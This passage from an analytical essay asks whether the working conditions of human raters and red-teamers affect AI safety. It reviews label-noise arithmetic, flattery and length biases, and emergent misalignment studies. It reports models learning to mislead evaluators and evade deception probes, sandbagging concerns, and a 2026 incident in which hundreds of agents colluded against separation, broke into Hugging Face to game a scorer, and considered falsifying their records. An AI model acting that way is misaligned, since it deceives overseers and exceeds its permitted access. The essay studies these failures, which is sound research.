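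The experiment's more general result is more convincing. Naming a different type of harm in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as testing a different model, which changed them by about 1.31. So when testers report few faults of some kind, the instructions may be part of the reason. However, a success rate doesn't measure how many distinct faults a tester finds, because a tester can score highly by exploiting one weakness repeatedly and still miss all the others.

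### Automated attacks and specialist testers

A developer can avoid much of the harm to red-teamers by having models do the attacking. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods; 190 were automated and 38 relied on people. These counts cover published work, so they show where researchers have put their effort, but not how developers divide the testing of a particular model. The people interviewed for *AURA* in 2023 were confident that automation would not replace them, but three years later Feffer and colleagues could use models for both the attacking and the judging.

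An automated attacker doesn't get tired or have nightmares, and it can make far more attempts than a person. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing a fault, the chance of missing it is 95 per cent after fifty independent attempts and about one in 22,000 after 10,000. But attempts by one model with one set of instructions are not independent. If the model never tries the kind of request that exposes the fault, more attempts won't find it.

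People still have to write the instructions and check at least some of the results. Feffer and colleagues had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed their system's output. Gillespie and colleagues worry that automation will make the remaining workers easier to overlook, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* suggests that they may be left with the strangest and most disturbing cases. Both are predictions, and a developer could prevent the second by giving people shorter shifts as machines take over routine work.

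Specialists are the other alternative to a crowd, especially for testing catastrophic risks. An ordinary crowdworker can't tell whether a model's advice on making a weapon would work. Ganguli and colleagues ran into this problem in 2022 and suggested having specialist organisations do such tests. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts, mostly in cybersecurity and in trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse of online services.

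This weakens the quality version of the inseparability objection. If specialists and automated systems do most of the testing for catastrophic capabilities, a crowdworker's low pay or distress will mainly affect the search for other faults, such as abuse and bias. Those faults matter, but finding more of them would do little to prevent mass death or a loss of human control.

Specialists can still have bad working conditions. In *AURA*, an interviewee whose team reviewed new product features said that their schedule was "always overbooked". Because specialist teams are small, each member's conditions matter more. Suppose five experts each have a 30 per cent chance of finding a dangerous capability. Together they will miss it 17 per cent of the time. If a shorter schedule halves each expert's chance, they will miss it 44 per cent of the time, however well they are paid. The time that developers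 allow for testing is probably the working condition that matters most for catastrophic risk.

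## How rating errors pass into a model

Even if poor working conditions make raters err more often, the resulting model may not behave any worse. Training uses many thousands of labels, and some mistakes cancel out. The quality version of the inseparability objection therefore depends on what sort of mistakes raters make. More labels can make up for random errors, as when a tired rater clicks on the wrong answer. But they don't remove systematic errors, which skew the labels in the same direction, as when hurried raters all favour the longer answer.

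### From choices to scores

A preference label records which answer a rater chose, but not how much better she thought it was. To get scores from such choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the probability of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

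P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If A is ahead by 1.39, it is 80 per cent. The difference in scores can also be calculated from the probability, p, as the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). An 80 per cent preference means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39.

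The reward model is a neural network that produces r, and the developer adjusts it until the probabilities it implies fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Raters see only a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the network has to learn features that the chosen answers share. One wrong label can therefore slightly change the scores of many answers that nobody rated, but correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh it.

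### Random errors

Suppose a careful rater would choose A with probability p, and random slips reverse a fraction ε of all labels. A can then end up marked as better in two ways. Either the rater preferred A and didn't slip, or she preferred B and did. The probability of a label favouring A becomes

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = p + ε(1 − 2p)

With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the formula gives p′ = 0.68. The difference in scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher. Rearranging the formula gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so slips multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε. That factor is positive whenever ε is below one half, so random errors can't reverse the order unless more than half of the labels are wrong.

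The developer needs more labels to compensate, because a smaller lead is harder to tell from chance. The uncertainty in a measured percentage falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a lead that has shrunk to 1 − 2ε of its true size needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to stand out as clearly. The table shows the effect on a true preference of 80 per cent.

| Labels flipped | Labels favouring A | Difference in scores | Labels needed |
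|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1 × |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6 × |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.8 × |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 6.3 × |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25 × |
| 45% | 53% | 0.12 | 100 × |

The last column is an approximation that works best when preferences are nearly evenly split. For an 80 per cent preference with 20 per cent of labels flipped, a fuller calculation gives about 3.8 instead of 2.8.

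Random error is therefore partly a question of price. If better conditions cut a workforce's random errors from 20 to 10 per cent, the developer would save money if each label cost less than about 1.8 times as much as before. If errors fell from 40 to 30 per cent, the limit would be four times as much. Above these limits, a developer that cared only about its model would do better to buy extra labels from the same badly treated people.

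### What happened when researchers flipped labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested how well training withstands labelling errors. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, used them to label pairs of answers from a smaller language model, and corrupted up to half of the labels. They then trained the smaller model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly from the labels, without a separate reward model. They measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model's answer scored higher than an answer from the same model before this training.

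When fewer than 30 per cent of labels were wrong, a ten-point rise in the error rate lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 per cent, the same rise could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45 per cent, but at 50 per cent it made the model worse.

The benefit of better conditions depends on how many mistakes raters already make. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that between 19 and 37 per cent of crowdworkers' preferences are wrong. In the experiment on wheelchair access, replacing a vague instruction with detailed rules cut the error rate by about 11 percentage points. If those errors had been random, the change would have helped a developer starting from a 25 per cent error rate only a little, but one starting from 45 per cent a great deal.

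Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) were more optimistic in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They trained reward models on four public datasets after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of the pairs, and they report that performance was unaffected until 30 to 40 per cent of labels were wrong. But their detailed results show that with 30 per cent of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9 and 95.4 per cent of their best accuracy. If the model at the bottom of that range had a best accuracy of 70 per cent, its accuracy would have fallen to about 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

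Even so, most of these reward models performed well. Shen and colleagues explain that flipping more labels moved the predicted probabilities towards 50 per cent but usually left the better answer slightly ahead, as in the table. They also found that the choice of dataset can matter more than its size. On a standard benchmark, 10,000 pairs from one dataset produced a better reward model than 140,000 from another, so buying more labels may help less than expected from the arithmetic.

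The two papers mostly emphasise different parts of the same curve, though one calls training highly sensitive to noise and the other calls preference datasets extremely tolerant of it. The steep losses come above 40 per cent noise, where the tolerance ends. The papers also measured different things. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can stay high while the difference in scores shrinks, but the size of that difference affects the final step of training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different language models.

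Real datasets also contain errors before researchers add more. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge each pair of responses in HH-RLHF, a public set of ratings from Anthropic, four times. GPT-4 reversed about 27 per cent of the labels in the training set. If GPT-4 was right about all of these, flipping 40 per cent of the labels at random would raise the error rate to about 45 per cent, where losses are steep. The increase is smaller than 40 points because some flips would correct existing errors. Gao and colleagues' experiment had no such hidden errors, because the reward model they used as the truth supplied every label.

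This may help to explain the larger losses in a recent experiment. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, flipped 20 or 40 per cent of the labels in part of HH-RLHF and in a set of summaries. They used each resulting reward model to pick the best of 20 answers from a small language model, then had GPT-5 compare the pick with the model's ordinary answer. For one language model, the picks on HH-RLHF won 63.4 per cent of comparisons with no added flips, 55.5 per cent with 20 per cent flipped and 43.9 per cent with 40 per cent flipped, so using the last reward model was worse than using none.

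Wang and colleagues also found that developers can undo much of the damage. A developer that knows ε can recover the original preference with the formula p = (p′ − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which turns 0.68 back into 0.8. Training with a version of this correction raised the win rate from 43.9 to 58.2 per cent. The correction did even better with DPO. In another language model, flipping 40 per cent of the labels lowered the win rate from 85.4 to 69.8 per cent under ordinary DPO, but only from 90.8 to 85.6 per cent with the correction. With Dr.DPO, a 2025 method tested for comparison, the win rate fell from 88.2 to 81.6 per cent.

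In practice nobody knows ε, so the developer has to guess. According to Wang and colleagues, guessing too high does no harm, but their proof assumes that one answer in every pair is truly better and that careful raters would always choose it. This assumption suits a question about arithmetic better than a reply to a grieving user, where careful raters may reasonably disagree. The correction also requires that fewer than half of the labels on a pair are wrong. Within those limits, a developer can deal with random errors without treating raters better, which weakens the quality version of the objection.

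However, these experiments mostly use artificial errors. Gao and colleagues tried to make some of theirs realistic, for instance by making mistakes more likely when two answers were close in quality, and found that the type of error mattered much less than the number. But none of their methods favoured any particular kind of answer, so their results apply much better to careless raters than to raters whose deadline pushes them all towards the same wrong choice.

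Liu and colleagues came closer to testing natural errors by training models on HH-RLHF before and after cleaning it. Cleaning raised one model's average harmlessness score from −9.7 to −8.9. These scores have no natural unit, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement is. The reward model that did the scoring may also share GPT-4's preferences, because its makers trained it with AI feedback. Besides correcting mistakes, the cleaning removed pairs that were toxic or too close to call.

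Some of the toxic pairs may not have contained a rater's mistake. A rater who has to choose between two harmful answers can correctly pick the less harmful one, and the label will still reward a harmful answer. Liu and colleagues removed 903 of 2,307 pairs from one harmlessness test set for this reason. Letting raters reject both answers would solve this problem, but more rest or better pay would not.

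### Errors that lean one way

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strained raters favour comforting answers, and they show how a small bias could pass into a model. Suppose raters in good conditions would split evenly between answers A and B, but they produce 20 per cent of the labels under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose A. A's share of all labels then rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, from 50 to 53 per cent. In the Bradley-Terry model, this gives A a score lead of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

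Collecting more labels doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 53 per cent more precise. The labels also give the reward model no information about what caused the lead. As the last row of the table shows, a strong preference of 80 per cent also appears as 53 per cent if random slips reverse 45 per cent of the labels. A developer who assumed that the errors were random and corrected for them would mistake a slight bias for a strong preference.

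The lean can grow in the last step of RLHF, when training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Developers normally limit this push, because a model trained only to raise the score might drift into strange text that happens to score highly. They subtract a penalty, with strength λ, for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's score, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A smaller λ therefore gives the scores more influence and lets the model move further from where it started.

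A score difference of Δr therefore multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(Δr/λ). With Δr = 0.12 and λ = 0.1, the factor is exp(1.2), or about 3.3. If the model would otherwise have given the two answers equally often, it now gives A about 77 per cent of the time when it gives either, so a lean that changed three labels in a hundred has changed about 27 of every hundred such answers.

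This result depends heavily on λ. Gao and colleagues used 0.5 for the equivalent setting in DPO, which would make the factor about 1.3. Lamparth and colleagues used 0.02, which would make it about 400. But the effect of λ depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. Real training also stops short of the ideal result, so even when λ is known, the formula only roughly predicts what a finished model will do.

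The same arithmetic shows that the damage is limited. With λ = 0.1, a genuine 80 per cent preference multiplies the odds of the better answer by about a million. If a lean cuts that preference to 77 per cent, the factor falls to about 180,000, and the model still gives the better answer almost every time. So a slight lean matters mainly when raters would otherwise be nearly indifferent. It could affect how warmly a chatbot talks to a lonely user, but it wouldn't lead a model to give out bomb-making instructions if nearly every rater preferred a refusal.

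A large bias among raters is more dangerous than a small one. If most raters prefer the wrong answer to a question, the reward model will learn to score it above the right one, and more labels will make the mistake more certain. This can happen when wrong answers are persuasive, as they were in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where evaluators had three minutes per question.

Shared working conditions also make a set of labels less reliable than its size suggests. Suppose a developer hires 1,000 raters through five suppliers, 200 from each. If everyone at a supplier has the same deadlines and disturbing material, they will tend to make similar errors, so the last person hired adds much less information than the first. The correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 when colleagues' labels are no more alike than those of strangers, and 1 when they are identical. For groups of n people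 who each give one label, a standard formula estimates the equivalent number of independent raters by dividing the total number by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With n = 200 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

In this model, correlation makes accidental leans more likely, though it doesn't create the three-point lean or make it larger on average. The typical chance error in a percentage near 50 is about 1.6 points with 1,000 independent raters and 7.2 points with 48. Hiring more people through the same five suppliers barely helps, because even 10,000 raters would be equivalent to only about 50 independent ones. Spreading the original 1,000 over fifty suppliers would make them equivalent to about 345 independent raters, unless all fifty suppliers imposed the same conditions.

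Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call their inputs illustrative, and the value of 0.1 for λ is also an example. Nobody has measured how strongly RLHF raters' choices are correlated. The calculation shows that a small lean could have a large effect, but it does not show that any real dataset has such a lean.

### Length, jargon and flattery

There is better evidence that training exaggerates certain tastes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that the two in each pair differed mainly in one feature: length, jargon, vagueness, list formatting or flattery of the user. They then compared people's choices with those of four reward models. On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices, so people slightly disliked them, and +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model.

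The original lean can be very small, as it was for jargon. When only one of the two answers in a sample of the training data contained jargon, that answer was labelled the better one 54.4 per cent of the time, close to the 53 per cent in the example above. Yet on the rewritten pairs the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half of the time. The 54.4 per cent needn't reflect any mistakes by raters. Answers with jargon may have been more expert, in which case the reward models learned to reward the vocabulary instead of the expertise.

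The reward models' strong preference for lists, by contrast, looks like one they learned correctly. When only one of the two answers had a list, the training labels favoured that answer 65.5 per cent of the time, and the people in the experiment liked lists about as much as the reward models did.

Flattery is the feature that worries safety researchers most, because a model that tells users what they want to hear may endorse a delusion or a dangerous plan. In this experiment, general-purpose language models used as judges chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. The reward models chose it no more often than people did. A developer that replaced tired raters with AI feedback from general-purpose models could therefore end up with a more flattering chatbot.

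The last step of training can exaggerate a preference for flattery even if the reward model doesn't. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite a mathematical analysis by Shapira and colleagues, which found, roughly, that training makes a model more flattering if, among the answers it might already give, the flattering ones get higher scores on average. Whether a bias toward flattery in the labels grows therefore depends on what else comes with flattery in the model's answers. If its flattering answers also tend to be wrong, and raters penalise errors, training may even reduce flattery.

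A developer that knows about a bias can try to remove it through training. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. This reduced the share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with most people from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. But for flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent, because the models already scored flattery lower than people did and the correction lowered their scores further.

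Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens (pieces of words) to 170, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 80 to 84 per cent while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty changed neither noticeably. The researchers suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, so answers sound more confident. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on fixing such biases reported enough evidence to rule out such a side effect.

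This gives developers a reason to keep bias out of the labels rather than rely on correcting it later. Better working conditions would help only if poor ones caused the bias.

### Whether poor conditions cause these leanings

No published experiment appears to have tested whether worse conditions make raters more drawn to length, jargon or flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid the people who judged jargon about $15 an hour, gave them at most three pairs in each study and required them to explain every choice. These raters' choices showed less preference for jargon than the labels in the training data, but the researchers suspect that rewriting the answers made the jargon stand out. They had no group working for less money or under a tighter deadline, so their results can't show whether good conditions explain the difference.

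Other evidence suggests that well-treated raters share some of these tastes. The people in that study had reasonable working conditions and still liked lists, and the unhurried lawyers in *JudgmentBench* seemed to favour longer answers. A developer could therefore treat its raters well and still end up with a long-winded chatbot.

Poor conditions could still strengthen these preferences. Haste should matter most for features that raters use in place of checking, such as length and jargon. A preference for flattery may depend less on time, because a rater who thinks a good assistant should agree with the user will probably still think so with an hour to decide. Clearer instructions would do more to change her mind.

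A supplier could test this by giving the rewritten pairs to two groups of raters with different deadlines, but the trial would have to be large. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected 300 human judgements for each feature, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a three-point difference, a supplier would need about 4,400 judgements from each group, and more if raters who work together tend to make the same mistakes.

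Routine checks of how often raters agree cannot replace such a trial. If raters split evenly on a pair, two of them will agree 50 per cent of the time. If a deadline shifts the split to 53–47, they will agree 50.2 per cent of the time, and no supplier would notice the difference. At $1 per judgement, the rate Bharadwaj and colleagues paid, the raters for the trial would cost roughly $9,000 for each feature.

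## Whether rater error could contribute to catastrophe

A chatbot that rambles or flatters people can harm them, but not on a catastrophic scale. Even if Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right that strained raters favour comforting answers, the likely victims are lonely or grieving users. The quality version of the inseparability objection refutes the exclusion argument only if raters' mistakes make far larger harms more likely. These mistakes might do so in three ways. Training could reward answers that only look right, until developers can't tell whether a powerful system is safe. Bad safety labels could leave a model willing to help someone make a weapon. Bad training data on one narrow subject could also make a model misbehave on many others.

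### Answers that only look right

In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, small models became better at persuading people of wrong answers after RLHF, and some of their methods would also make a dangerous system harder to inspect. On the reading questions, they cherry-picked or made up evidence and argued consistently for false conclusions. On the programming tasks, they wrote faulty code that was harder to read and still passed every test the evaluators devised. Evaluators often approved these wrong answers with confidence.

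Suppose a developer asks one model to inspect a more powerful one for dangerous behaviour. If training has rewarded reports for looking thorough, the first model may write a convincing report that misses the danger, and the developer may release the second model because of that report. Wen and colleagues similarly worry that RLHF could leave people wrongly believing they control an AI system. But they tested only reading and coding exercises, so applying their findings to safety inspections is an extrapolation.

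Existing tools may not catch the problem. Researchers sometimes look for deception with a probe, a simple program that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its output is flawed. One probe almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. But when Wen and colleagues tried the same method on models that ordinary RLHF had made misleading, it did no better than chance.

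However, the programming result is weaker evidence about raters' working conditions than it seems, because the reward didn't come from raters' verdicts. The researchers had noticed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests available. This rule's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. Training against a shallow check can therefore produce misleading code whether a person or a computer does the checking. Raters with more time might write harder tests, but Wen and colleagues didn't try giving them more.

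### Safeguards against dangerous requests

If raters mark dangerous text as harmless, the filters and refusals that developers train on those labels get weaker. But a catastrophe would also require a model that can provide dangerous information that is hard to find elsewhere, a user who can act on it, and the failure of every other safeguard.

A slightly worse filter also makes little difference against a determined person. If poor labels raise the share of dangerous requests that a filter misses from 1 to 2 per cent, a single attempt becomes twice as likely to succeed. But if attempts are independent, somebody who tries 300 times already has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and the worse filter raises that only to 99.8 per cent. Somebody serious about building a weapon will probably try more than once, so the developer would gain more from noticing repeated attempts than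 from a slightly better filter.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that safety labels can be poor even when raters do what the developer asks. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to check the safety of 92,840 pairs of answers from two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred answer was unsafe in 82.2 per cent of pairs, because annotators only had to mark the safer of two answers. In HH-RLHF, the rejected answer was safe in 87.2 per cent of pairs, because "rejected" meant less helpful. Only 11.8 per cent of all pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

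Instructions are one of annotators' working conditions, so this supports part of the quality version. But longer deadlines or counselling would not have helped, because the labels measured something other than what a safety developer needs to know.

Wrong safety labels can also make a real model less safe. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2, an openly available language model. After training on preference pairs, it sometimes complied with harmful requests that included an innocuous formatting instruction, but refused the same requests without one. Safety tests don't usually include such instructions, so they would miss the fault. They found training pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused. Xiao and Aranguri then swapped the labels on the 30,000 pairs that their method ranked as most responsible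 for the fault, about 8 per cent of the total, and retrained the model. Its rate of harmful answers fell by 78 per cent.

This is good evidence that mislabelled pairs can undermine refusals without anyone intending it. But it isn't evidence about tired raters, because another language model, GPT-4o, graded the answers. The requests also involved much less serious harm than mass death. For example, one was for something hurtful to say while yelling at one's parents.

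### Bad data on one subject

The third route starts with an experiment first reported in 2025 and published in Nature in January 2026. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that included a security flaw and didn't mention it.

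Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time and gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time, compared with none for the original model. The fine-tuned model proposed that AI should enslave humanity and sometimes gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

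Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the 20 per cent figure comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6 per cent on a set of 48 that the original researchers had fixed in advance. When those researchers presented the insecure code as teaching material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. This suggested that the model was responding more to the apparent bad intent behind the code than to the flaws themselves.

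In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect in fields far from programming. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct ones did not. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank to somebody who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because a hurried checker is more likely to miss subtle errors.

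Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, which is closer to how raters influence a model. They used an automated grader to reward another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, and o3-mini also became misaligned in many of the fields they tested. So scores that consistently favour bad answers can be enough to cause misalignment, even without bad examples for the model to copy.

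### How much bad data is needed

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, keeping the total at 6,000, to measure what share had to be incorrect to cause misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75 per cent. They also found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to make a misaligned model behave well on nearly all of their test questions.

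These results made emergent misalignment look fairly easy to avoid, but the tests may have missed some of it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the data. But when the researchers told it to format its answers like code, the rate was 22.3 per cent with only 20 per cent insecure code in the data, and some misalignment remained with 5 per cent insecure code.

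In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model always answered "I feel bored on a road trip" safely, but when the request mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on the insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good conversations also sometimes misbehaved, but only when a question resembled the bad data. A small, concentrated batch of bad data can therefore leave a fault that the usual tests miss.

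The number of bad examples is also a poor predictor of the damage. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and it gave misaligned answers to about 45 per cent of test questions. Removing a random fifth of the advice hardly changed this rate. Removing the fifth that their method ranked as most influential lowered it to about 40 per cent, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent.

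Paulo and colleagues trained the model only on bad advice and found that about 300 of these examples, or 5 per cent of the set, were enough to produce roughly the full effect, while about 60 were not. In the study by Dubiński and colleagues, 5 per cent is instead the share of bad examples in the training data, which had 19 good examples for each bad one.

### Whether ordinary mistakes resemble this data

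Annotators don't usually write bad advice on purpose, so it matters whether misbehaviour spreads because the advice appears intentional. Researchers disagree about this. On one account, a model already contains a sort of malicious character, learned from its original training text, and fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens it. Nadaf supports this account by showing that blocking a related pattern of internal activity during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, though it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. If this account is right, honest mistakes should do less damage than malicious answers.

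*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes the idea of an evil character and reports that misbehaviour depends largely on how close a test question is, in the model's internal representation, to the bad data. If so, well-meant errors about dangerous chemicals might still affect answers to similar questions. Nadaf's own results also cast some doubt on the role of intent, because models trained on the educational version of the insecure code gave at least as many misaligned answers as those trained on the original. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists several rival explanations, including properties of the training process, and describes the question as contested.

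The best direct evidence comes from an appendix to the OpenAI paper. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mistakes people had made in ordinary life, including 6,000 functions with security flaws from public software and about 5,000 poor answers to mathematical questions. They also fine-tuned it on good human work for comparison. The models that remained coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1 per cent of the time. Some models became incoherent and gave strange answers, a few of them harmful, but this also happened after training on good human work. The researchers conclude that this is probably a different effect from emergent misalignment, although they don't rule out that human data can cause emergent misalignment.

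These human errors resemble the work of annotators who write example answers more closely than they resemble preference labels. The error rates that Gao and colleagues cite for crowdworkers' preferences aren't directly comparable to the 25 per cent of bad health advice that caused misalignment, though the figures seem close. A wrong preference label often means only that a rater chose the weaker of two acceptable answers, and random mistakes partly cancel out. Raters would recreate the conditions of the reinforcement learning experiment only if they consistently rewarded wrong or harmful answers on some subject. They are most likely to do this on subjects where they can't tell a persuasive error from the truth.

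The experiments resemble sabotage more than a tired rater's mistakes. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately poison a company's training data, and bad treatment might give an annotator a motive to do it. But this motive is speculative, and none of these studies involved mistreated annotators.

### How much judging people still do

One objection to the quality version is that raters are becoming less important. Many developers now use AI feedback, in which a model judges the answers, often against written principles. For some tasks, they base rewards on automatic checks, such as a program that tests whether code works. Raters' deadlines don't affect these judgements, just as testers' fatigue doesn't affect automated red-teaming.

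Some recent projects have used models for all or nearly all of their preference grading. GPT-4o graded the answers behind OLMo 2's 378,341 preference pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese language model whose developers had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b score several answers to each prompt, then treated the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest as rejected.

Outsiders can't calculate a similar share for the largest companies, which disclose little about their annotation. Wang and colleagues write that OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic have all used reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result. Google says its raters' scores don't directly train its models. But companies are spending billions of dollars on expert rubric writers, which suggests their models still need human judgement. The evidence suggests that companies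 are using fewer people to make routine comparisons and more to decide how machines should make them.

The developers of LLM-jp-4, for example, had to decide what the judge model should count as helpful. They kept a pair of helpfulness answers only if the better one scored above 6 out of 10 and beat the other by at least two points. They also discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model wouldn't just learn to write more. Xiao and Aranguri used GPT-5-mini to decide whether answers were harmful, but checked its judgments against human labels.

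A rater's mistake can do more damage when it shapes an automated grader than when it affects one comparison. Suppose a company asks ten doctors to grade 500 medical answers, then adjusts an automated grader until it agrees with them. If the doctors are short of time and reward confident answers, the grader may apply the same preference to hundreds of thousands of other answers. The company might also take the grader's close agreement with the doctors as proof that it works well.

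So AI feedback weakens the quality version of the argument for crowdworkers who compare answers, but it makes the conditions of rubric writers and expert graders more important. These people tend to earn more, so the case for improving their conditions rests mainly on time, clear instructions and job security. AI feedback also introduces its own errors, such as GPT-4o's mistakes in the OLMo 2 data, which better working conditions for human raters could not have prevented.

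### Tasks beyond a rater's ability

Another objection is that working conditions won't matter much once models do things that people can't check. Nobody could reliably judge a thousand-page proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, however well rested and well paid.

A simple calculation shows how far this objection reaches. Suppose a rater can't recognise a fraction *a* of a model's errors however long she looks, and misses a fraction *m* of the others. The total she misses is

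*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*

If better conditions reduce *m* from 50 to 25 per cent, the total share of errors the rater misses falls by (1 − *a*) × 25 percentage points. That is 22.5 points when 10 per cent of errors are beyond her ability to catch, and 2.5 points when 90 per cent are. As models take on harder work, *a* should rise and the benefit of better conditions should shrink.

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, well-paid evaluators still approved many wrong answers, which appears to support the objection. But the reading questions were within human ability, since people without a time limit had supplied the correct answers, so the short deadline was probably part of the difficulty. The deadline probably also made the programs harder to judge, as evaluators usually ran two or three simple tests, while the full check used an average of 34. Researchers can measure how often people are wrong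 only when somebody knows the right answer, so such experiments can't show directly what will happen on tasks that no human can do.

Researchers hope to deal with such tasks through scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. In weak-to-strong generalisation, for example, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model's answers will be better than the supervisor's labels. Wang and colleagues warn that this could fail because a model that has learned to perform badly on purpose in one area may do the same in areas where nobody can check.

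Another approach is to have a model point out possible mistakes in an answer. If this works, *a* will fall, because raters will recognise errors they couldn't have found by themselves. They will still have to decide whether each criticism is right, which takes time and concentration. The ability objection is therefore strongest if scalable oversight fails. If it succeeds, a tired or hurried rater could again be the reason a dangerous error gets through.

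### The attack on Hugging Face

The remaining objection is that a rater's mistake doesn't appear in the account of one of the best-documented serious incidents of 2026. That July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human help) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for OpenAI over a total of six days at its offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI didn't pay for the work but could remove non-public information from the report.

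The investigators found that about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test had communicated with each other, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then took part in the attack. Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. They tried to get a passing mark from the automated scorer anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that scorer worked. In the cases the investigators saw, when agents considered falsifying the record of their actions, their written reasoning was about fooling the scorer, not people.

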